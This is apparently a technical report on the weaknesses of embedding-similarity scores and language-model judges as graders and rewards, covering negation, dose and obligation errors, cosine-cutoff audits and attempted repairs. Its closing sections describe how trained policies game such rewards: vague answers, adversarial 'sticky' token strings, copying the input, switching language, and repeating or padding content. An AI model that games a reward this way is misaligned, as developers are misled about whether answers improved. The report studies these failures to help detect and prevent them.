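| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.933 |
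| BLEU | 0.667 | 0.865 |

Twelve models form 66 pairs. SemScore's tau of 0.879 means that it put 62 of them in the same order as people did. BERTScore did so for 61, so SemScore leads by one pair.

The high correlations also describe averages of 252 scores, which have random errors about 16 times smaller than those of individual scores. The models ranged from the original GPT-3, which had no instruction training, to GPT-4, and such large differences are easy to detect after so much averaging. SemScore was less accurate near the top, where it ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo fourth and people ranked it second. A reward scores one answer at a time, without this averaging, and is often used to compare similar answers.

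#### Language-model judges in 2026

Many evaluations now give a language model the reference answer and ask it whether the answer being tested is correct. The model can ignore differences in wording and check for the fact that matters. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, uses Qwen3-32B as the judge. On 300 answers, the judge agreed with human labels 92.67% of the time. It only had to decide whether each answer was correct, with the reference answer available, which is easier than grading an essay.

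*Robusto-2* (2026) switched from embeddings to a judge when comparing people's and models' answers about driving scenes. A low cosine similarity could mean that two answers disagreed or that they were about different things. The judge first decides whether the answers can be compared, and only then whether they agree. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) argues that embedding similarity follows wording more than agreement in meaning, so a cosine grader can accept a wrong answer.

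Automatic judges also make mistakes. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two open models with human raters. The correlation with human scores was 0.275 for Llama-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models scored too high on average, and they agreed with each other more than either agreed with the human raters. These models are small and fairly old, so we can infer little from them about the best judges of 2026, but the results show why agreement between two automatic judges is weak evidence that both are right.

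A rubric, or list of what a good answer must contain, can make a judge's task more specific and let the judge credit a good answer that differs from the reference, like the longer advice about the egg. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared automatic scores with the ratings of a judge that used a rubric and of a human annotator. Only ROUGE-L and TF-IDF, which compares weighted word counts, tracked either set of ratings. Air traffic controllers use many standard phrases, so matching words may be more informative there than in ordinary conversation. The human was more lenient than the judge, especially on the answers that the judge rated lowest.

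### Scoring a model with its own reward

If developers train a policy to raise its similarity score on one encoder, a higher score on that encoder is poor evidence that the answers improved. The score can rise because the content is better or because the policy has learned phrasing that the encoder scores too highly. Suppose training raises the average similarity on that encoder by 0.10, with 0.04 from better content and 0.06 from such phrasing. The increase would be 0.04 on an encoder without this bias and 0.07 on one with half the bias.

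*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), a paper on machine translation, calls this problem metric interference. It can arise when a score is used to select a model's outputs at test time, filter its training data or provide its preference labels. According to the paper, the effect on evaluation should be strongest when the score is used to select outputs directly. The rise in embedding similarity in the Tibetan study may be an example. BLEU rose there too, but it also measures closeness to the reference, so it can't detect when an answer is better than the reference.

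Switching to another encoder may not solve the problem. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* found that interference also affects scores that share misleading correlations with the one used in training. Several of the rewards in this report use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which was trained on the same collection of about a billion text pairs as SemScore's all-mpnet-base-v2, so the two encoders may well overrate the same things.

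Language-model judges can have a similar link to the training data, because they tend to favour answers from their own model family. Chang and colleagues used an OpenAI judge, and the policy trained on references from OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest among those trained on a single language model's references. It beat the policy trained on Claude's references by only 0.5 points, a gap small enough for such a preference to explain.

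An independent check needs a measure whose errors are unlikely to match those of the reward. Developers can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run a program to test it. For open-ended writing, people can compare answers without knowing which policy wrote them, and preferably these people didn't design the reward. The comparison should include a policy trained on the same prompts with a different reward, because comparing only with an untrained baseline can't separate the effect of the similarity score from that of extra training. Reporting the length and formatting of the answers helps readers judge whether these could explain the result.

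If a language model replaces the human raters, developers need to compare its ratings with people's on answers from the trained policy, because training can produce answers that the language model overrates. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the untrained 3B model averaged 3.59 from GPT-4 and 3.21 from people. After training with the 3B reward model, the policy's answers averaged 710 words, and its average rating was 3.99 from GPT-4 but 2.55 from people.

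## Why a high similarity score does not show the same meaning

An answer can have high cosine similarity to the reference and still contradict it. In *RFCLLM* (2026), a test of how well language models understand network protocols, a grader with a cosine cutoff of 0.6 accepted "Disconnected" where the right answer was "Connected". It also rejected a correct description of a protocol step that used more words than the reference. A language-model judge graded both answers correctly.

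### What "the same meaning" requires

Two texts are related if they are about the same subject, whatever they claim about it. They are paraphrases if they make roughly the same claim in different words. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Entailment may hold in only one direction. Two texts are semantically equivalent if each entails the other in the given context.

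The table applies these relations to the sentence "The nurse must give the patient 5 mg of morphine".

| Second sentence | Related? | Paraphrase? | Entailment | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse must not give the patient 5 mg of morphine" | Yes | No | Neither way | No |
| "The nurse must give the patient 50 mg of morphine" | Yes | No | Neither way | No |
| "The nurse should give the patient 5 mg of morphine" | Yes | Debatable | From the original only | No |
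| "The patient must give the nurse 5 mg of morphine" | Yes | No | Neither way | No |
| "The nurse is required to administer 5 mg of morphine to the patient" | Yes | Yes | Both ways | Yes |

All five sentences are related to the original, so an encoder that measures only relatedness may not separate them. The sentence with "should" is the hardest to classify. On the usual reading, an obligation implies a recommendation but not the reverse. A reader who doesn't care about the difference might still call the sentence a paraphrase of the original.

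Equivalence also depends on context. "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equivalent as answers to a question about the capital of France, but not on their own. *BALAR* (2026), a paper on AI agents, therefore uses a language model to check whether each text entails the other, given the prompt. It also accepts entailment in only one direction if neither text contradicts the other, because a correct answer may leave out minor details. This rule would treat "should" and "must" as equivalent.

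*Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) measures equivalence as the geometric mean of the entailment scores in each direction, so scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Cosine similarity has no such link to equivalence, because contrastive training only brings matched texts closer together.

Human similarity ratings, which researchers often use to test encoders, don't measure equivalence either. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, describes the usual scale, converted to run from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.2 means two sentences share only a topic, 0.6 means they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and 1 means they are completely equivalent. Cao points out that the scale is mainly about topic and has no clear place for a sentence and its negation.

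Cao added or removed a "not" in thousands of sentences from one of these datasets. The encoders gave a sentence and its negation about the same similarity as pairs that people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8. They scored close paraphrases, which people had rated above 0.8, as more similar to the original sentence than its negation about 77% of the time. In one failure, the widely used encoder bge-base gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.88 to a paraphrase and 0.96 to its negation.

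### An audit of cosine cutoffs

Software developers often use a cutoff on cosine similarity to check automatically whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, published in August 2026, Scott Frias audited several of these checks. One was a guard in a working AI system, meant to catch rewritten instructions that no longer matched the original. It raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60.

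Frias tested the guard on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction and 15 faithful rewordings, and it approved all of them. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The lowest score among the 56 edits was 0.832, far above the cutoff.

A stricter cutoff would have helped very little. Even when Frias chose the cutoff using the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58, while guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad edits caught and the share of faithful rewordings approved.

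#### Which edits the guard missed by most

Frias used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare kinds of edit without choosing a cutoff. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewording gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen bad edit. Suppose two rewordings score 0.90 and 0.80 and two bad edits score 0.85 and 0.70. A rewording scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means every bad edit scored above every faithful rewording.

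| Kind of edit | First test set | Separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Negation is the best-known weakness of embeddings, but this guard had much more trouble detecting weakened obligations and changed quantities. This may be because "must" and "should", or "5 mg" and "50 mg", appear in nearly the same contexts, so an encoder learns similar vectors for them. When similarity is used as a reward, an answer with the wrong dose or a softened warning could score almost as high as the reference.

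#### Answer graders and other checks

The answer grader in LlamaIndex, a library for building software on language models, does nearly the same job as a similarity reward. It compares an answer with a reference and accepts the answer if their similarity is at least 0.8. On Frias's test pairs, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder, and accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often.

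A filter in LangChain, another such library, removes documents that are too similar to one already kept. When a document disagreed with the one already kept, the filter dropped it 20% to 90% of the time. Frias also tested five cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.95, taken from existing software and vendors' advice, with nine encoder set-ups and two tasks. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and the best was 0.700. None of the four software test suites that Frias examined included two texts with similar wording and opposite instructions, so developers who relied on them wouldn't have noticed the problem.

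### Why some tests make encoders look worse than blind

Lexical overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common, can distort a test of this kind. People usually change only a word or two to reverse a sentence's meaning, but replace most of the words to paraphrase it. In an ordinary test set, sentences with the opposite meaning therefore share more words with the original than paraphrases do.

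Frias separated the two factors with a two-by-two design. Here is an example for the instruction "Keep the door locked at night".

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | "Keep the door bolted at night" | "Secure the entrance after dark" |
| Opposite instruction | "Keep the door unlocked at night" | "Leave the entrance open after dark" |

Frias measured overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The original and "Keep the door unlocked at night" share five of seven words, which gives 0.71. The original and "Secure the entrance after dark" share one of ten, which gives 0.10. The gap in Frias's data was even wider, with averages of about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for complete rewordings.

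An ordinary test set compares only two of the four cells: opposite instructions with high overlap, and the same instruction with low overlap. When Frias tested the encoders this way, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder set-up and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. An encoder that could not detect the reversal would score about 0.5, so these encoders appeared to do worse than chance.

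The full design compares sentences with the same level of overlap, such as "bolted" with "unlocked". Under this design, the same encoders scored between 0.440 and 0.815. On high-overlap pairs, the two best encoders, bge and mxbai, separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks. The guard's own encoder was close to chance, at 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

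At least the better encoders can therefore represent negation to some extent. But overlap had a much larger effect on the scores than meaning did. When Frias held the meaning constant and compared high overlap with low overlap, the AUROC was between 0.975 and 1.000 for every encoder set-up.

The unbalanced test is a misleading measure of what encoders represent, but it is fairly close to how people use them. The answers in a GRPO group differ in how many words they share with the reference. An answer that copies the reference but reverses the meaning of one word could easily outrank a correct answer that uses different words, even under one of the better encoders. A fixed cutoff has the same problem, because the best cutoff for pairs with high overlap differed from the best one for pairs with low overlap by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and task.

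#### How much the audit can support

The balanced test has only 10 pairs per cell for each task, and the 95% confidence interval for the best result, 0.900, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. The audit has one author and one set of labels. A single language model generated the test pairs, which are short instructions in the style of software or clinical documents. The separately written test set came from an isolated session with a language model, not from an independent person.

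The guard's failure is better established than the ranking of encoders, because every bad edit scored far above the cutoff. But the guard is the only working system that Frias tested end to end, and one with a different encoder and cutoff could do better.

### Larger tests of particular edits

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 encoders on about 13,000 examples. The method converts a sentence into a graph that records who does what to whom, changes the graph according to a rule and generates a new sentence from it. Swapping the roles in "The snake bites the tiger", for example, gives "The tiger bites the snake". An encoder passes if it places the original closer to a true paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the edited sentence.

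| Edit | Share of cases in which it fooled the encoder |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 31.0% |
| Add a negation | 29.2% |
| Swap roles | 20.8% |
| Remove a detail | 10.3% |
| Replace a word with a broader one | 8.7% |

The last two figures probably understate how highly encoders score vague answers. To ensure each edit changed the meaning, the researchers kept only those that an entailment model labelled as contradictions with more than 90% confidence. Replacing "snake" with "animal" usually produces a sentence that the original entails, so the filter would have removed most edits of this kind. The test also didn't cover quantities or weaker obligations, where the guard in the audit was least accurate.

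These results support the audit's finding about overlap. The paraphrases came from two datasets, one where they shared most of their words with the originals and one where they shared far fewer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, LaBSE scored 0.97 on the first, the best result of any encoder, but only 0.54 on the second. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a deeper version of the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 used in RLNVR and SD-E², fell from 0.92 to 0.56. The best encoder overall, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.95 and 0.80.

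An encoder's rank on MTEB, the general benchmark, only moderately predicted its rank on this test (rank correlation 0.54). Developers choosing an encoder for rewards would do better to test it on edits that matter for their task.

Encoders need a separate test for numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled with numerical detail. Growth of 2% and growth of 20% are very different results for a company, but sentences reporting them can differ by a single character.

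Similar errors appear when researchers use embeddings to grade answers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting*, used the encoder GTE-large to compare a reference answer with a model's answer and with a negated version of the reference. The model's answer was closest to the reference, but the negated version came next. This is only one example, but such scores would be a problem in a reward, because an answer that denied the reference would score nearly as high as one that agreed with it.

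### Why a single vector loses these differences

An encoder has to fit a text's topic, details and logic into one vector. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that this causes trouble when training also keeps texts close to others about the same things. The simplest way to place a text near each of its parts is to add up the parts:

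e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖

If a sentence's embedding is the sum of its word vectors, word order has no effect on it. For example, if the vectors are (2, 0) for "dog", (1, 1) for "bit" and (0, 3) for "man", and "the" is left out, both "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" add up to (3, 4). Their cosine similarity is therefore 1, even though they mean different things.

Real encoders keep some information about word order, because their layers update each token's vector with information from its neighbours before pooling. The theory, which Ralev and colleagues adapt from work on image encoders, implies only that some pairs of sentences with different meanings can't be reliably separated from paraphrases. It doesn't predict how common such pairs are.

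Longer texts make the problem worse, because a changed word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a sentence of more than 40 words about funding for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the negation appeared to be the smaller change. Many answers that developers reward are much longer than that sentence.

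### Testing the obvious repairs

The most natural fixes are to choose a better encoder, correct for overlap or use an entailment model instead. Frias tried all three on the guard's two test sets. Guessing would score 0.5 in every row, but the scores in the last row are AUROC, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Repair | First test set | Separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
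| One of the best encoders from the balanced test, with a cutoff | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine similarity with lexical overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

None of the repairs worked on the separately written data. Frias predicted before the test that the second repair would pass. It failed because overlap isn't a stable clue. The faithful rewordings in the first set had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 with the originals, while those in the second set ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. A developer who tested only on the first set would have thought the problem was largely solved.

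The second set contains only 10 faithful rewordings, so these results are imprecise. The entailment model's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so a modest benefit is still possible.

### Training encoders on negation and hedging

Another approach is to change what the encoder learns. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) started with all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder behind SemScore. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. For "I will go to school", a negated version is "I will not go to school" and a hedged one is "I will probably go to school". They trained the encoder contrastively, with the hedged sentences as positives and the negated ones as hard negatives.

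The similarity of "Global warming is real" to "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while its similarity to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

The researchers tested the new encoder on four existing benchmarks and compared it with Llama-3-8B, a language model that processed the texts together. NevIR tests whether a model matches two queries to the right documents when the documents differ by a negation, and guessing scores 25. ExcluIR contains searches that exclude something, and guessing scores 50. Results on the other two benchmarks are correlations between predicted and correct similarity scores, with each correlation multiplied by 100.

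| Test | Original encoder | Trained on negation and hedging | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.1 | 40.6 | 74.0 |
| ExcluIR | 69.3 | 73.1 | 91.7 |
| Cannot | 34.9 | 55.7 | 44.2 |
| M3-Counterfactual | 16.2 | 47.3 | 56.1 |

This repair carried over to separately written data. The encoder improved on all four benchmarks, and Truong and colleagues found no exact matches between the benchmarks and their training data. But the encoder still failed on more than half of the NevIR examples, and none of the benchmarks used the score as a reward.

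The training also lowered the encoder's scores on general benchmarks, from 43.1 to 35.8 for retrieval and from 80.3 to 77.5 for sentence similarity. For a reward, the drop in retrieval matters less, because the encoder only has to compare an answer with a reference.

Hedging is a bigger concern because this training uses hedged sentences as positives, which teaches the encoder that "probably" makes little difference. Truong and colleagues included "should" in the list of hedging words they gave GPT-3.5, so the training could make it harder to detect a change from "must" to "should", one of the worst errors in the audit. They didn't test for that error separately. A developer who needs a reward that penalizes weakened obligations or warnings could use the weakened versions as negatives instead.

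#### Other kinds of hard negatives

Ralev and colleagues trained four encoders with negations, swapped roles and reversed positions (such as "left" for "right") as hard negatives. Similarity fell clearly for negations and reversed positions, but swapped roles remained hard to separate from other pairs. Retrieval scores dropped by 8% to 9% for three encoders and by 40% for the fourth. Both versions of each encoder trained for the same amount of time, so part of the drop may come from having less time for ordinary retrieval examples.

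They also tried keeping the token vectors instead of pooling them, which gives a grid of cosine similarities between every token in one text and every token in the other. Taking the best match for each token, as BERTScore does, gave near-perfect scores to sentences with changed meanings, because when two words swap roles, each still has a close match in the other sentence. A small network trained to read the whole grid did much better, but the test sentences came from the same generator as its training data, so the results don't show whether it would work on edits from another source.

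### Adapters for a finished encoder

An adapter is a small add-on that changes an encoder's output without retraining the encoder. Cao used a simple one that multiplies each position in the vector by a fixed weight. The weights come from groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a negation. A position gets a larger weight if it helps bring the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation is.

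Suppose the vectors are (0.96, 0.28) for the original, (0.60, 0.80) for the paraphrase and (0.96, −0.28) for the negation. The original has a similarity of 0.80 to the paraphrase and 0.84 to the negation, so the negation wrongly ranks as closer. The original and the negation differ only in the second position. Doubling that value in all three vectors changes the similarities to about 0.78 and 0.49, which puts the paraphrase first. This works for the same reason that rescaling changed the cosines in Steck and colleagues' models.

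Cao learned weights for eight encoders from sentences with a simple "not". Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.9% on other sentences from the same dataset, but only from 58.6% to 61.0% on SemAntoNeg, a separately written benchmark that combines negations with opposites, such as "not cold" for "warm". Guessing on SemAntoNeg gives 33%.

When Cao learned new weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples, accuracy on the rest of that benchmark rose by about 14.5 points. The encoders' vectors therefore contained useful information about these negations, but weights that worked for one kind of negation didn't work well for another. An adapter could be an easy improvement for a developer who has examples of the errors that matter, but it is unlikely to fix negation in general.

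### Entailment models

Two sentences are equivalent if each entails the other, so entailment models can be used to test for equivalence. But many were trained on pairs of complete, carefully written sentences, and they can be too strict with ordinary answers. A table in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) compares "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" with "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body". The cosine similarity was 0.974, but the entailment model didn't find entailment in both directions.

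Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested similarity scores on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. When they changed the key fact in a correct answer, an ordinary sentence encoder still gave the two versions an average similarity of 0.91. When they compared a short correct answer, such as "It is Paris", with a much longer one that stated the same fact, an entailment model gave an average score of only 0.29. A reward based on that model could penalise a correct answer just for being short.

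Specialised training can help, at least on similar text. Jiang and colleagues' bioinformatics study tested how well systems could classify a medical answer as entailing, contradicting or neutral to a reference statement. A general entailment model was right 27.0% of the time, a GPT-4 model 59.9%, and a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task 89.8%. The fine-tuned model's training data came from the same project, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. The general model was also at a disadvantage because it could process only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to split the longer texts.

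### An encoder that reads the question

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare answers to the same question. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B, and another language model marked each one correct or incorrect. They treated two correct answers as a matched pair, and a correct answer with an incorrect one as an unmatched pair. No one had to label whether two answers meant the same thing.

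The encoder reads the question together with one answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters. For a correct answer a, another correct answer p and an incorrect answer n, the loss is

max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2)

If the incorrect answer has a similarity of 0.9 and the correct one 0.8, the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero when the correct answer's similarity is at least 0.2 higher than the incorrect one's. The incorrect answer is a hard negative.

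The researchers used the encoder to detect wrong answers. A language model answered each question 20 times, and more disagreement among the answers suggested the model was less likely to be right. They replaced the comparison step in seven existing methods with the encoder and tested each method on 18 combinations of model and dataset. This improved 120 of the 126 results. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76 for separating wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. The encoder was also about 30 times faster than an entailment model because it processed each answer once instead of every pair.

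This is the strongest evidence for a repaired bi-encoder, because none of the training data came from the test datasets or the tested models. Most of the gain came from the training pairs. Without the question as input, the average AUROC fell only from 0.759 to 0.742.

The method assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable for a question with one short factual answer, but two good essays or pieces of advice can make quite different points. Hoche and colleagues measured how well the encoder detects wrong answers, not how well it works as a reward.

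### Judges that compare both texts

A language-model judge can read both texts together, with the question if needed. In Truong and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B beat the negation-trained encoder on three of the four benchmarks without being tuned on data like the test data, which is good evidence for pairwise judging. Llama-3-8B did worse only on Cannot, where it had to give each pair of sentences a similarity score.

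Asking a language model judge for a similarity score can bring back some of the encoder's problems. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) changed one sentence in each of a set of Wikipedia passages and had seven language models score the similarity to the original from 0 to 100. All seven lowered their scores most for a negation, less for a changed name and least for a swap of "and" and "or". But the models used the scale very differently, so a cutoff chosen for one judge may not work for another.

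Factors other than the edit also affected the scores, which rose as the passages got longer. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently gave scores close to 100 to 19-sentence passages that differed only by a negation in the middle sentence. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave some edits scores 5 or 6 points lower when they came in the first half of the passage. Unrelated surrounding text raised the average score in 19 of 21 combinations of model and edit.

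A high score for a long passage with one negated sentence can still be right, because most of the passage is unchanged. The score is a problem only if the negated sentence contains the fact that matters. For a reward, it makes more sense to ask the judge whether the answer contradicts the reference on any important point than to ask how similar the two are. Aksoy and colleagues tried several definitions of similarity in the prompt, which changed the size of these effects but not their direction, so a better definition alone may not be enough.

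## What happens when a policy is trained to raise the score

An encoder that overrates one answer in a thousand looks almost perfect on a fixed test. If the encoder also supplies the reward, that answer can become the policy's usual answer, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not they are good.

Suppose a policy's ordinary answers have a similarity of 0.80 to the reference, and one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores 0.95. On a test of 1,000 answers, the bad answer raises the average score by only 0.00015. But the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the policy before training, r is the similarity score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 0.02, the bad answer's probability relative to the ordinary ones grows by a factor of e^(0.15/0.02) ≈ 1,808,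 and its share of answers rises from 0.1% to 64%.

Training also changes which outputs the encoder has to score. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, such as its mean similarity to the references, and let J₂(π) be its average true reward, such as the share of correct answers. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

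J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers what the developer wanted.

A proxy reward is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Whether such a pair exists depends on what the proxy leaves out. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner gets fewer clean rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards two of the rooms, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms. But this proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can choose rooms at random, with any probabilities. They prove that over all such policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy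 the same way or one of them is constant.

Nearly every similarity reward is therefore hackable. The definition requires only that a harmful change exists, so a reward can be hackable even if training never makes that change.

Here is an example with invented similarity scores. The reference is "Take 5 mg twice a day with food." A correct paraphrase scores 0.80, an answer with the reference's wording but the wrong dose scores 0.90, and an off-topic answer scores 0.30.

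| Policy | Correct, other words | Wrong dose, same wording | Off-topic | Mean similarity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.61 | 50% |
| Midway | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.79 | 80% |
| End of training | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.88 | 20% |

At first, similarity to the references and the share of correct answers both rise, because the policy stops going off topic. The policy then learns how the references are usually phrased without learning the doses. Similarity keeps rising while the share of correct answers falls, and a developer who tracked only similarity would miss the decline.

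### Known ways to raise the score

#### Generic answers

If a policy can't predict which reference a prompt is paired with, a vague answer can score higher on average than a specific guess. Suppose two references are equally likely and have a similarity of 0.6 to each other. Copying one of them scores 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, an average of 0.80. An answer whose embedding lies midway between them scores 0.89 against either reference.

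A machine learning contest on the website Kaggle shows this with a real sentence encoder. Competitors saw a text before and after a language model rewrote it, and had to guess the instruction the model was given. The organisers scored each guess by the cube of its cosine similarity to the real instruction. *Solution Summary*, a competitor's account, reports that guessing the same vague request to improve the text for every item scored 0.63, while a language model the competitor had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.62.

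Cubing the similarity penalises wrong guesses more, but it doesn't always remove the advantage of vague answers. In the example with two references, the vague answer still scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.61 for the specific guess. The specific guess would score higher only if the references were less alike. If their embeddings were at right angles, for instance, the specific guess would score 0.50 and the vague answer 0.35.

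People found the contest's winning sentences, so the contest is evidence about the score rather than about reinforcement learning. The evidence from training is weaker. The RLNVR posts shrank to a title and a link, and the entropy collapse that Plashchinsky saw would be consistent with a policy repeating stock phrases.

#### Nonsense text

In *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, Yüksel looked for text that would score higher than the vague sentences on the same test. A simple program went through ten positions in turn, tried every token in the vocabulary at each one, and kept the token that gave the highest average similarity to a pool of instructions. The result, "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", had a higher average score than any natural sentence.

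Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Sticking to the Mean* that repeating "lucrarea" in a sentence pulls its similarity to almost any other sentence towards about 0.8 under the encoder sentence-t5-base. They found 868 such "sticky tokens" in 40 encoders, including 21 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which supplied the rewards in RLNVR and SD-E². Adding a sticky token would raise the score of an off-topic answer and lower the score of an answer already above the value the token pulls towards.

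Neither study trained a policy, so this route is plausible but not yet demonstrated. A language model almost never writes such strings, so reinforcement learning would have few chances to reward them. The policy would probably learn a readable exploit first.

#### Copying the input

In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite English texts so that translation systems would translate them badly. To discourage degenerate output, part of the reward was the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the original and the rewrite. In early versions, this part kept rising as the similarity approached 1. The policy then made only minimal edits, and training collapsed sooner.

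They replaced it with a reward of 0.5 for a similarity of at least 0.70 and −0.5 otherwise. This removed the incentive to copy, but the policy still collapsed later. After 2,000 steps, the most common word pair in its rewrites was "go to", which appeared 30 times. After 3,500 steps, it was "high high", which appeared 1,965 times.

The reward for difficulty probably caused this second collapse, since the policy kept reusing phrases that translate badly. The similarity reward was too weak to stop it. Its weight is 0.8, so the policy loses 0.8 points when it fails the threshold. The difficulty reward is five times the fall in predicted translation quality, capped at 2, so a fall of 0.16 offsets that loss.

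#### The wrong language

The script check in the Tibetan study was meant to stop the policy from mixing languages, but Zhang and colleagues didn't show that a policy rewarded for similarity alone would mix them.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into easy Japanese. The reward added a readability score to BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference. The Llama model eventually stopped writing Japanese, exploiting the readability score rather than the similarity score. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, while a Japanese translation of the same sentence scored 0.40 and 0.69. Writing in English therefore raised readability by 0.59 and lowered BLEURT by only 0.12.

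#### Repetition and padding

A policy can also raise its score by adding content that might match the reference. The best-documented case is in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, where Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two answers and write a critique. They rewarded critiques that made the same points as a human's. A language model judged which points matched, so this reward is similar to an embedding reward but isn't one.

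The first reward was recall, the share of the human's points that the critique covered. The policy learned to write far too many points, and its benchmark results got worse. The next reward was F1, which also takes into account how many of the critique's own points match the human's. After longer training, the policy wrote the same point again and again.

Repetition can raise F1 if the judge counts every copy as a match. Suppose the human made two points, and the critique makes three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. If the critique makes the matching point eight times, precision rises to 8/10 and F1 to 0.62. Wang and colleagues gave the reward only when F1 was above 0.5, so repetition alone would earn the reward in this example. They responded by telling the judge to check for repeated points first.

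Their fixed test did not reveal this problem. On 49 critiques that people had labelled as right or wrong, recall over all the points agreed with the labels 93.9% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching, the best result of any method. F1 over the same points reached only 85.7%. The model that wrote the test critiques had not been trained to maximise recall, so it would rarely have exploited that metric.

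There are similar cases with other scores:

- *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a policy that listed many emotion words to increase its chance of matching the right ones. The reward matched words and did not use a sentence encoder.
- The cross-encoder reward in *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* led to severe verbosity despite a length penalty. The penalty starts only when an output is 2.5 times as long as the median of its batch, so a policy can avoid it by making all its outputs longer together.
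- In the Kaggle contest, joining four guesses into one raised the competitor's score from 0.62 to 0.64, so padding can raise cosine similarity too.
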